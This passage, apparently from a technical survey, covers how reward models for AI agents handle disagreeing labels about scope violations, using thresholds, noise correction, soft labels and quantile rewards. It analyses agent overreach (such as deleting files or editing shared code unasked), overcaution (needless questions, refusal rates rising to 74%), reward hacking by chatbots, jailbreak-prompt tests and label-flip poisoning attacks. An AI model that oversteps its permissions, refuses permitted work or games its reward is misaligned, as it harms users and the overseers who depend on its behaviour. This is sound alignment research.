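A developer who wants a single label for each action can choose the voting threshold deliberately. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard method, which is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost. Let P be the probability that an action is a violation. Labelling it overreach is a mistake with probability 1 − P, so the expected cost is (1 − P) × c_false-flag. Labelling it permitted is a mistake with probability P, so the expected cost is P × c_miss. If correct labels cost nothing, flagging is cheaper when

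P > c_false-flag / (c_false-flag + c_miss)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5. Majority vote is therefore the right rule only when the two errors are equally bad and the vote share is a good estimate of P.

Developers have little hard evidence about how serious each error is. A crude estimate could use the severity ratings from Mittal and colleagues' survey, which are 1.93 for needless questions and 4.24 for bypassing security controls. These ratings would put the threshold at about 0.31, so two flags out of five would be enough to count.

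The threshold should also vary with the action. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, approving a fraudulent one costs it the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 40%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. Similarly, one objection in five might be enough to penalize an agent for permanently deleting a folder but not for rewording a comment.

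Elkan advises developers to estimate probabilities from the training data as it stands and apply the costs afterwards. The common alternative is to change the mix of training examples, for instance by keeping only a quarter of the permitted ones to get a threshold of 0.2 from a learning method that normally uses 0.5. Elkan argues that this has little effect on the classifiers that some standard methods produce. For scope labels, Elkan's advice is a reason to store each labeller's vote, because majority labels alone don't show which permitted actions drew two objections.

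### When a vote share is not a probability

The threshold applies to the probability of a violation, and a vote share can be a poor estimate of it. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) explains that a figure such as 0.4 can mean either that a label has a 40% chance of being correct or that 40% of people would choose it.

If the five labellers represent users who want different things, the developer can use the vote share directly in the cost formula. Two flags then suggest that about 40% of users would object. This exceeds the threshold of 0.2, so the developer should penalize the shared edit.

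Suppose instead that there is a correct answer and labellers sometimes miss it. Each labeller is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, and 10% of all shared edits are violations. By Bayes' rule, an edit flagged by three of five labellers then has a 31% chance of being a violation, and an edit flagged by two has a less than 3% chance. With the same votes and the same threshold of 0.2, the developer should now accept the edit that drew two flags, which reverses its correct label.

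The vote share can also understate the chance of a violation. If half of all shared edits were violations, three flags would mean an 80% chance, not 60%. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) criticizes earlier work for treating the share of annotators who choose a label as the probability that it is correct. It notes that the majority of a panel of independent judges becomes more likely to be right as the panel grows, even if the majority's share of the vote stays the same.

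In Shu's experiment, seven model judges assessed pieces of code that Shu also ran through a full set of tests. On the cases that split four to three, the panel rejected 33.7% of the correct code. Shu's figures imply that only about 27% of the code rejected by four votes to three was wrong, although 57% of the judges had voted against it. About 80% of all the code was correct, and several of the judges were too strict.

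Shared mistakes also make agreement less informative. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, so the panel gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. At the same correlation, a panel of five would be worth about 2.7. Five copies of one judge would always agree, so five flags from them would give no more information than one. With the error rates above and 10% of edits being violations, five flags would mean a 99% chance of a violation if the labellers were independent, but only 31% if they were copies.

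A panel of five is also a small sample. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech labels with three to six annotators per item, uses a simple correction that replaces k votes out of N with (k + 1)/(N + 2). It also uses the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates how often each annotator errs. Under the simple correction, one flag out of five becomes 0.29 instead of 0.2, and the gain from the shared edit under a soft label falls from +0.1 to almost zero. An action that nobody flagged would get 0.14, and the agent would lose reward for it if a developer used that value as a penalty.

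## Experiments that correct, down-weight or drop doubtful labels

If labels conflict because some labellers made mistakes, a developer can try to correct for the mistakes before training the agent. Researchers have tried adjusting every label for an estimated error rate, reversing or weakening labels that looked wrong, and discarding doubtful examples. They tested these methods mostly on chatbot answers, and sometimes on mathematics and content moderation. None of the researchers trained an agent on scope labels, so any conclusion about whether these methods make agents permissive or timid is an inference.

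### Adjusting labels for a known error rate

Suppose a judge has a false-flag rate, a, of 0.1 and a miss rate, m, of 0.3. Let y be 1 when the judge flags a run and 0 when it does not. Over many runs, real violations average 0.7 instead of 1, and permitted actions average 0.1 instead of 0. The noise-corrected estimate removes both distortions:

corrected label = (y − a) / (1 − a − m)

If a judge flags 70% of real violations and 10% of permitted actions, the correction counts a flag as 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 and no flag as −0.1 / 0.6 = −0.17. The corrected label then averages 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 for a real violation and 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0 for a permitted action. Each corrected label is wrong on its own, but the labels are unbiased, so the errors average out over many runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) applied this idea to reinforcement learning, and *Noise-corrected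 GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to GRPO.

Correcting the labels increases their variance. The denominator, 1 − a − m, is Youden's index, J, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels that carry no information. The variance of the corrected label is m(1 − m)/J² for a violation and a(1 − a)/J² for a permitted action, which gives 0.58 and 0.25 here. With a = 0.4 and m = 0.5, J is only 0.1, so a flag counts as 6, no flag counts as −4, and the variance for a violation is 25. The developer would then need about 43 times as many labels to estimate the penalty for a violation equally well.

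For an agent, the correction mostly means a larger penalty. With λ = 1 and the first judge's raw labels, the average penalty is 0.7 for a violation and 0.1 for a permitted action, a difference of 0.6. An overreach that raised the task reward by 0.8 would still gain 0.2 over complying. After the correction, the difference in penalty is 1, so the same overreach would lose 0.2. Uncorrected errors of this kind therefore make an agent more likely to overreach. Under GRPO, the correction has the same effect as raising λ from 1 to 1/0.6, or about 1.67, because the rest of the formula adds the same constant to the reward of every attempt in a group.

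El Mansouri and colleagues prove that GRPO's normalization cancels the correction when the label is the whole reward, as in mathematics training where an answer is either right or wrong. To fix this, they divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free labels would have produced. They tested this on school mathematics problems, training the small model Qwen3-0.6B with two existing reward models as imperfect graders. Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 75.2% with one grader and from 76.5% to 79.1% with the other.

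Luck may explain part of these gains. El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the label correction without the new divisor. By their proof, this should have changed nothing, but accuracy with the second grader fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. A separate test used a variant of GRPO that skips the division, with labels that accepted 40% of wrong answers and rejected 50% of right ones. The same model reached 48.4% without correction, 56.3% with it and 74.3% with clean labels, so the correction recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy.

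### Correcting preferred and rejected answers

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. For scope, a pair might consist of a run that writes a separate invoice function and one that edits the shared function. Let L(A, B) be the training loss when the data record that A beat B, and suppose that a fraction ε of pairs have the two answers swapped. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the ordinary loss with

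robust loss = [(1 − ε) × L(A, B) − ε × L(B, A)] / (1 − 2ε)

This is the earlier correction with a = m = ε, so 1 − 2ε is J. If 20% of pairs are swapped, the loss for the recorded order is multiplied by 1.33 and the loss for the opposite order by −0.33. Averaged over swapped and unswapped pairs, the sum equals the loss on clean data. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean data, or 2.8 times as many when 20% are swapped and 25 times when 40% are.

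The robust loss adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight of every pair without identifying which pairs are swapped. At ε = 0.4, this adds 2 to a weight that normally lies between 0 and 1. Swapped pairs therefore push the model harder in the wrong direction, and the method relies on correct pairs outnumbering them. When Chowdhury and colleagues used this loss to train a model to write positive film reviews with 40% of pairs swapped at random, the average sentiment score was 0.99, the same as with clean data. DPO scored 0.88, and a version that only treated every label as slightly uncertain scored 0.83.

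Real labelling errors are seldom random. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) made the chance of a swapped preference label depend on properties of the two answers, such as their length. With 40% of pairs swapped this way, a small model trained with the robust loss picked the better chatbot answer in 47.7% of test pairs, worse than both guessing and ordinary DPO (51.9%).

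### Finding the labels to reverse or soften

An earlier study, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), first tried to find the bad labels. It trained ten reward models on the same chatbot comparisons, changing only the order of the examples. For each pair, it subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's and averaged the difference across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning that the models on average gave a higher score to the answer the human had rejected. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest averages, 54% of those near zero and 96% of those with the highest.

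Wang and colleagues then found that reward models trained only on the lowest-scoring fifth of the data did worse than guessing, and that reversing those labels made the same data useful. Soft labels, which lowered the target by a fixed amount rather than using a vote share, stopped the reward model from learning superficial patterns in the most clear-cut pairs. An adaptive margin, which requires a wider score gap for pairs whose responses the ten models scored further apart, improved accuracy on its own. But a chatbot trained against the margin-only reward model drifted from its starting behaviour as fast and erratically as one trained against the unmodified reward model. Drift stayed steady when Wang and colleagues also reversed or softened the doubtful labels.

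On held-out pairs with their original human labels, reward models trained on unaltered labels did better than those trained with the doubtful labels reversed or softened, which suggests that those labels were not all random mistakes. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting to noise, but a model can't learn to predict random mistakes in pairs it has never seen. The pattern in the doubtful labels could be a bias that many raters shared, or a real preference that conflicted with most of the data. Training ten models on the same data would not easily distinguish the two.

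While the model trains, Xu, Ye and colleagues estimate the probability that each pair's label is swapped. The estimate can use the length of the answers, how predictable the text is to the model, and how far apart the model currently scores the two answers. When the model is undecided between the answers, a pair with a swap probability of 0.2 keeps 60% of its normal weight, one at 0.4 keeps 20%, and one at 0.5 gets no weight. Above 0.5 the weight is negative, so training pushes the model towards the opposite order.

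With 40% of pairs swapped, this method picked the better answer in 70.8% of test pairs, while ordinary DPO fell from 68.2% on the original data to 51.9%. The gap was much smaller when a judge compared the answers each model wrote with the starting model's, preferring the new method's answers 69.8% of the time and DPO's 64.4%. The test favoured the method because Xu, Ye and colleagues generated the swaps with the same type of formula that they used to detect them, though they gave the detector only length as input.

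Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, applied keep-or-reverse filtering to 40 million pairs. In the large automatic stage, they kept pairs whose label agreed with their current reward model and sent the rest to language-model judges, which were given similar pairs that humans had already labelled. About 26 million pairs remained. When they added discarded pairs with the labels reversed, their 8-billion-parameter reward model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. They had reserved the pairs originally labelled by people for an earlier stage, so most of the labels they reversed here came from other models. A reversed label in this dataset is therefore less likely to have been a person's considered minority view.

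Giving labellers better evidence also helped. In a smaller experiment, filtering with human labels raised the average score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering with language models alone. In another, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers produced a gain of 0.4 points. Adding a description of what a good answer should contain raised the gain to 1.1, and a full protocol with search engines and other tools raised it to 3.2. For judging whether an agent stayed within scope, the nearest equivalent would be to give raters the rubric, the user's earlier approvals and the final state of the files before trying to repair their labels statistically.

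### Dropping pairs and training on what remains

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, sorted chatbot comparisons by how a reward model's loss on each pair changed during training. The loss stayed low on robust pairs and was high on non-robust pairs, where accuracy was poor. On ambiguous pairs, the loss fluctuated and predictions were near random, and on inspection many of these pairs were hard for people to judge too. The researchers trained a reward model on each group, then a chatbot against each reward model, and had GPT-4 compare the chatbots' answers with reference answers. On requests for help, the chatbot based on the full dataset won 32.0% of comparisons and lost 25.0%. The one based on robust pairs alone won 40.7% and lost 21.6%, and the one based on ambiguous pairs alone won 25.3% and lost 47.4%.

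Nobody knows in advance which pairs are robust, and a model that filters its own training data tends to keep the examples that fit its existing mistakes. Zhang, Jing and colleagues therefore trained two reward models side by side, each learning from the pairs on which the other had a low loss. With 40% of the labels in a public chatbot dataset swapped, a standard reward model scored 64.4 on the benchmark RewardBench, a self-filtering one 67.6 and the paired models 74.4. Even when no labels had been swapped, the method dropped 20% of each batch and still beat the standard model. The researchers take this as evidence that the original data contained bad labels.

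Dropping pairs can protect against deliberate tampering, even without checking whether their labels are wrong. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who can flip the labels of a limited number of pairs. They remove or down-weight the pairs that would do the most damage if flipped. They tested this in a simple model built on text features, with 30% of 160,000 pairs flipped to cause maximum damage. The KL divergence from the model trained on clean data was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 with down-weighting and 0.018 with removal. Against an attacker steering the model towards a chosen target, removal improved on an equally regularized control by only 9.3%. They also found that when fewer pairs are flipped, the loss of good data can outweigh the protection.

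The most damaging pairs in this method are those whose two answers differ most. If a developer used it on scope labels, it might remove comparisons between a careful run and a flagrant violation and keep the borderline ones, which is the opposite of dropping contested cases.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) define disagreement differently in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a study at Meta. They sampled six answers from a model for each of 677 expert-labeled posts and accounts, and called an example easy if all six answers matched the label, hard if none did, and a disagreement if only some did. Disagreement here is among one model's answers, not among the experts. They then trained a model with GRPO on different subsets and measured F1, which combines precision and recall, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance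 across all thresholds.

| Training examples | Number | F1 | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Disagreement and easy (hard ones removed) | 601 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Easy only | 566 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Disagreement only | 61 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Liu, Lu and colleagues write that removing hard examples consistently improved performance, but their figures show that performance fell slightly when they removed only those. It improved when they also removed the easy examples, leaving 61 mixed examples on which the model was inconsistent. The reported group sizes also don't add up, since 76 hard, 61 mixed and 566 easy examples make 703. The result supports choosing examples the model is still unsure about, but it is little evidence that labels on hard examples are harmful.

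### Whether scope has a true label to recover

Apart from the moderation study, these methods assume that each example has a correct label and that labelling sometimes flips it. Several experiments built this assumption into their data. Chowdhury and colleagues kept only pairs of film reviews with clearly different sentiment scores before swapping the labels on any of them. Xu, Ye and colleagues removed close calls from one of their test sets. Such tests measure how well a method recovers from mistakes about clear cases, and leave out the cases people would contest.

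Estimating the error rates also requires some correct answers. El Mansouri and colleagues used about 1,494 mathematics problems with known solutions, and Zhang, Jing and colleagues suggest relabelling a random 5% of the data with experts or a stronger model. When labelling whether an agent overstepped its scope, it is easiest to be confident about runs whose prompts state the limits. Error rates measured on those runs would probably be too low for tasks with unstated limits.

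Even with expert labels, error rates depend on whose labels are treated as correct. In Lim and Neo's 300 questions-only runs, the annotator would have upheld about 29 of the judge's 52 flags. If the annotator was right, the judge had a false-flag rate of about 8% and missed no violations. If the judge was right, the annotator missed 44% of violations.

The formula also assumes that every permitted action is equally likely to be wrongly flagged. Even if the comment and documentation edits that Lim and Neo's judge flagged were acceptable, the correction would still give each one a penalty of about 1, because it spreads the judge's errors evenly over all permitted runs. Uneven errors can also make the agent more timid, and the correction can make this worse. Suppose a permitted documentation update raises the task reward by 0.05, and the first judge wrongly flags 10% of such updates but never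 flags a run that leaves the files alone. With raw labels, updating the file earns 0.05 less than doing nothing. With the correction it earns 0.12 less, because the correction works like a larger λ.

If users really differ, treating dissent as error discards the minority's view. Suppose 40% of raters object to the shared edit because they represent users who would mind, and the developer records this as error rates of a = m = 0.4. A flag then counts as 3 and no flag as −2. With five raters, two flags average to 0 and three average to 1, the same labels that majority vote would give. A run that nobody flagged would average −2, which the penalty formula turns into a bonus of 2 points when λ = 1.

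Filtering by loss can also remove too many labels of the rarer kind. Experiments on chatbot comparisons can't reveal this problem because every comparison has one winner and one loser, whereas violations are usually rarer than other scope labels. Agents overreached in 19.2% of runs in AuthorizationBench, so a filter that dropped the fifth of examples with the highest loss could, in the worst case, remove every violation. If the reward model starts out permissive, its losses are highest on violation labels, and dropping them would make the agent more permissive. The filter would instead drop examples of permitted work if the reward model started out too strict.

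The same risk applies to hard examples, as the moderation study defines them. A model that labels comment edits harmless would be wrong every time it judged a comment edit that Lim and Neo's rubric flags. Dropping those runs as noise would remove the examples that could teach the agent that the rubric forbids such edits.

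## Experiments with soft labels and distributional reward models

Other researchers assume the opposite, that a split vote contains information about people and should affect the reward. Some train models to predict the vote share, and others train them to predict a distribution of possible rewards. Their experiments use chatbot answers, hate speech and photographs, so applying the results to agent overreach requires further inference.

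### Borda count and strong objections

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, ordinary reward models rank options by Borda count, the average share of comparisons won. Under that ranking, a strong objection counts no more than a mild one. Suppose an agent finishes its task and then tidies the project folder without being asked. Of its users, 80% value the clean-up at +1, and 20% value it at −20 because they lost files they needed. Leaving the folder alone is worth 0 to everyone. Because 80% of users prefer the clean-up, a Bradley-Terry model scores it 1.39 points above leaving the folder alone, even though its average value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2. An agent trained on that reward model would learn to tidy folders.

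The ranking also depends on which other options raters compare. Suppose the agent could offer to clean up instead of doing it, and everyone values the offer at +0.5. The clean-up wins 80% of its comparisons with the other two options, while the offer wins 60% on average. If raters also compare three clumsy replies that everyone values between −1 and −3, the clean-up still wins 80%, but the offer wins 84% and ranks first, although nobody's values have changed.

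Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. That condition is unlikely to hold for judgments of scope, because people disagree sharply about an unrequested clean-up but hardly at all about leaving a folder alone. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even an unlimited number of them. Numerical ratings of single runs avoid this problem, because a model fitted to them by least squares learns the average.

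Like a comparison, a yes-or-no overreach label doesn't record how serious an objection is. If one in five people flags an action, the soft label is 0.2 whether that person lost a week's work or only disliked a new file name. A severity rating would record the difference, but it would also give more influence to anyone who exaggerates. Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that giving extreme preferences their full weight could be dangerous.

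### Predicting a spread of rewards

Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, comes in two versions. The mean-and-variance model predicts an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each option and assumes that the values follow a normal distribution. It then predicts

P(raters prefer a to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The categorical model has a fixed list of evenly spaced values and predicts a probability for each one. To find the chance that a beats b, it adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which a's value is higher, and counts ties as half. In both versions, the training loss for a comparison that a won is the negative logarithm of the predicted chance that a would win.

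Neither version can learn the −20 in the clean-up example. If leaving the folder alone has a value of 0 and no spread, the mean-and-variance model matches the 80% vote by setting μ to 0.84σ. Its predicted average is then positive for any σ, but the true average is −3.2. The categorical model can put 80% of its weight above zero and 20% below, but the comparisons don't show how far below. A normal curve also fits two separated clusters of opinion poorly, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that people's ratings of chatbot answers often cluster or polarize.

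A low quantile does reflect some people's objections. In the mean-and-variance model, the 0.01 quantile is μ − 2.33σ. For the clean-up this is negative (−1.48σ), so a reward based on this quantile favours leaving the folder alone.

Comparisons also do not determine μ and σ, because doubling both for every option leaves all the predictions unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out this problem in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* and solve it by adding two coarse labels for each answer, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second. Then its average quality is 1, and 0 is about one standard deviation below that, so σ is about 1. For scope, the two thresholds could be "acceptable" and "clearly what the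 user wanted".

In the experiments, the predicted averages and spreads were strongly correlated without these extra labels, so the spread provided less separate information than it appeared to. Adding the labels weakened the correlation and raised a small reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. The model was trained on MultiPref, a public dataset of chatbot comparisons. The labels came from other models, so they could introduce those models' biases.

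### A test on jailbreak prompts

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters chose the more helpful and honest answer for some pairs and the less harmful one for others. The reward model's input did not include which instruction the raters had followed, so the instruction was hidden context.

The test used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with a safe answer and a harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful answer higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with raters about which of two answers to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

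| Reward model | Training comparisons | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, average | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

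Both distributional models preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did when answers were scored by the average of the predicted distribution. Scoring by a low quantile instead cut the categorical model's rate from 32.1% to 13.4%. Harmful answers to these prompts tend to be helpful in a narrow sense, so the two sets of raters score them very differently, and the low quantile reflects only the low scores.

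Using the low quantile did not reduce the categorical model's helpfulness accuracy, but that measure would miss most kinds of overcaution. It is based on pairs of answers to harmless prompts, and gives little evidence of whether the reward model would prefer a needless refusal. Siththaranjan and colleagues also did not train a chatbot on these rewards. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) uses the same two measures to compare distributional preference learning with a competing method, and it also scores reward models by their choices between existing answers.

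Siththaranjan and colleagues also use the spread as a diagnostic, by calculating the share of the variation in scores that the visible text explains. For the mean-and-variance model, that share was 0.89 on the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 on the harmlessness ones and 0.53 on the two together. A developer could run the same check on scope labels to see whether raters are applying different standards. It would not show whether those standards are legitimate, because hidden context in this framework includes carelessness as well as real differences between people.

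### Reward models on split preferences

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al.) examined two datasets that had kept each annotator's vote. Annotators disagreed on which answer was better in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, which had three to five.

The researchers classified samples of these conflicts by hand, allowing several causes for each. Length was the most common cause, a factor in 38% of the sampled MultiPref conflicts and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Unclear requests were a factor in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. Of these causes, unclear requests are the closest to disagreements about an agent's scope, because both answers can follow from a reasonable reading of what the user wrote.

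Zhang and colleagues then trained standard reward models and measured how far apart they scored the two answers in each pair. A model trained on majority scores from HelpSteer2 separated the answers by 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when they agreed on a tie, and 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. That reward would push a chatbot towards one side of a controversy nearly as strongly as towards an answer everyone preferred.

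Training on every vote separately did not fix this. It lowered the Bradley-Terry model's confidence in the winner on split pairs, but it also lowered it on agreed pairs, from 0.79 to 0.67 on MultiPref. Fang and colleagues found the same shrinkage with soft labels, and explain that a small gap in scores can mean either that people disagree strongly or that nobody cares much. If three in five labellers prefer a run that edits the shared invoice function, and three in five prefer one wording of an explanation to another, an ordinary reward model learns the same gap of about 0.4 in both cases.

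Zhang and colleagues measured detection as the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen split pair as more contested than a randomly chosen other pair, so guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref, the standard model trained on majority labels scored 0.458, slightly worse than guessing. Their mean-and-variance model scored 0.615, with almost the same accuracy as the standard model at picking the preferred answer. The 2023 loss scored 0.549 and picked the preferred answer only 53.3% of the time. Unlike the 2023 loss, their version also uses ties and whether each preference was slight or strong.

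A score of 0.615 is modest, so a penalty for predicted disagreement would often fall on uncontroversial actions and miss contested ones. The best result, 0.648, came from a categorical model trained on HelpSteer2's individual ratings from 1 to 5, which is another reason to collect ratings.

### Judges that favour complying

Zhang and colleagues also tested language models as judges of contested pairs in which one answer complied with a possibly harmful request and the other refused. The judge preferred the complying answer in 68% of these pairs and the refusal in 18%, with ties in the rest. When both answers were refusals, a refusal that plainly stated it could not comply won only 22% of the time.

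Requests for clarification did badly too. On prompts with several possible meanings, the judge scored answers that covered multiple interpretations 8.48 out of 10 on average, and answers that asked the user what they meant 6.94. Zhang and colleagues separately checked 50 prompts that their reward model rated as highly divisive. In six of them, one chatbot had asked for clarification, and it lost five of those six comparisons.

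This is direct evidence that a judge can lean permissive in cases where people disagree. An agent rewarded by such a judge would probably learn to act on its best guess instead of asking. But the judge had a general prompt about which answer was better, and its refusals concerned harmful content. A judge using a rubric about whether the user authorized an action could lean the other way, as the strict verdicts on comment edits in Lim and Neo's audit suggest.

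### Soft labels in classifiers

The penalty formula can directly use the vote share predicted by a scope classifier, so soft-label training would help if it made those predictions more accurate. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* compares training on soft labels with training on majority labels, using small classifiers on top of fixed, pretrained models. The three tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness, and sorting ambiguous photographs. Soft-label training raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence task and left it about the same on the other two.

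The larger benefit was a closer match to the annotators' distribution of labels. The paper reports an average improvement of 32% in KL divergence, but its results imply 32% for the photographs, 16% for politeness and 13% for sentences, which average about 20%. The sentence task had 100 annotators per example, and few developers could afford that many to judge whether an agent stayed within scope.

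A vote share based on only a handful of votes is unreliable, and a model can memorize its errors. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested this by training an image classifier from scratch on 10,000 photographs. One version trained on the vote shares (soft labels), while another trained on a single label per photograph, redrawn at random in proportion to the votes on each pass over the data. They scored each model on how well it predicted the labels of the full group of about 50 annotators, where lower is better. With five votes per photograph, random labels scored 0.560 and soft labels 0.586. With all the votes, the two were nearly equal, at 0.505 and 0.510, and majority labels scored 0.728.

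The advantage of random labels was small and rests on five repetitions per setting. It also depended on drawing a new label each time, since keeping the same random label for 50 passes raised the score to 0.669. The technique belongs in reward model training because, under GRPO, drawing a random label for each run can turn a soft penalty into something closer to a majority vote, as the earlier calculation showed.

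Hate speech is a harder test, because annotators there seem to disagree about a threshold, much as labellers do about trivial edits. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three annotators labelled each post as normal, offensive or hateful. The annotators disagreed on nearly half of the training posts. In 42.6% of the contested test posts, they disagreed only over whether the post was offensive or hateful. Annotators also highlighted the words behind their decisions, and those who chose different labels highlighted much the same words as those who chose the same label. This suggests that they responded to the same content but used different thresholds.

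Muhumuza and colleagues trained one model on majority labels, one on soft labels, and one with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. They averaged the third model's predictions across annotators.

| Training labels | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on contested posts | Confidence when wrong about offensive versus hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.710 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.648 |
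| Separate annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.495 |

Soft labels did not make the model more accurate on contested posts, and the model that treated annotators separately was less accurate. Accuracy may be the wrong test here, since it requires one correct label for a post on which three people disagreed. The confidence figures matter more for a reward, because a developer who multiplies a classifier's confidence by λ would penalize a doubtful verdict less with soft labels than with majority labels. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the way people label should change, and recommend a graded scale of harm instead of the two categories.

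### From a low quantile to a timid agent

A low quantile would push an agent towards restraint wherever labellers split.

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space by clearing old log files, and one labeller in ten thinks it should have asked before deleting anything. Deleting the files earns a task reward of 1. Asking first earns 0.8 because it delays the work, and no labeller calls it overreach. With λ = 1, the soft label gives deletion a reward of 0.9, so the agent learns to delete without asking. If the reward is instead the 0.05 quantile across labellers, deletion earns 0, which is the reward under the one objector's label, and asking still earns 0.8. The agent then learns to ask, although nine labellers in ten thought it already had permission.

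The same thing happens for nearly every contested action, because labellers rarely have a reason to mark asking, stopping or refusing as overreach. The scores for those responses have almost no spread, so their low quantile is close to their average. The rule also treats a labeller's mistake the same as a real objection. If each of five labellers independently flags 10% of permitted actions by mistake, about 41% of permitted actions will get at least one flag.

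Asking can still be the right choice, especially if the files can't be recovered. By the formula in Elkan's paper, a 0.05 quantile suits a developer who considers a missed violation 19 times as bad as a false flag. For the 0.01 quantile in the jailbreak test, the ratio is 99. Such ratios may be reasonable for instructions on building weapons, but they are hard to defend for log files. A developer could also have labellers mark needless questions and refusals as faults. Asking would then get some low scores too, and the quantile would compare two contested options instead of always choosing the one labellers agree on.

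Training a model on restraint can make it refuse many harmless requests. In an experiment from *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training the model Qwen3-8B on refusals of political requests reduced its unsafe responses from 26.3% to 0.1%, but raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts from 2% to 74%. A safety score alone would have missed that increase. The experiment is only an analogy here, because it trained on examples of refusals and did not use a quantile.

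### Chatbots trained on these rewards

Three studies use some version of these ideas to train a chatbot. None involves an agent with permissions, and none reports how often the trained model refused or asked needlessly.

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) comes closest to a low-quantile test. Its reward model predicts 19 quantiles of an answer's score, and the reward is the average of −e^(−λr) over those quantiles, where r is the score at each quantile and λ here sets the strength of the aversion to low scores. Low scores affect this average most, so an answer with one very bad possible score gets a lower reward than a steadier answer with the same mean. Dorka trained one 8-billion-parameter model on this cautious reward and another on the plain average. The cautious model had higher values in the lowest quarter of its predicted scores and a similar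 average.

That result suggests that caution can have little downside, but the evidence is limited. Dorka scored both chatbots with the reward model used to train them. The predicted spread also came from datasets with scores for qualities such as helpfulness and safety. Dorka leaves training on conflicting labels for the same answer to future work.

Fang and colleagues did train on split votes. They built reward models from MultiPref, used each to train a chatbot with 1 billion parameters, and scored the results with a larger, separate reward model. The chatbots trained on majority labels and on an ordinary mean-and-variance model soon got worse, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking, where chatbots learn to score well without improving. Their version, with the two extra labels, stayed stable. When they left the chatbot unchanged and used the reward model only to choose the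 best of several answers, lower quantiles gave better results. Choosing among answers cannot make a model more timid in general, so the finding may not carry over to training.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the most aggregation rules of any study. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to gender-related prompts, and people rating the same answer gave different scores about 85% of the time. From the toxicity ratings, the researchers made five training sets: all the ratings, the majority rating, only unanimous cases, one rater's rating, and the rounded average. They trained chatbots on each set with DPO, across seven base models.

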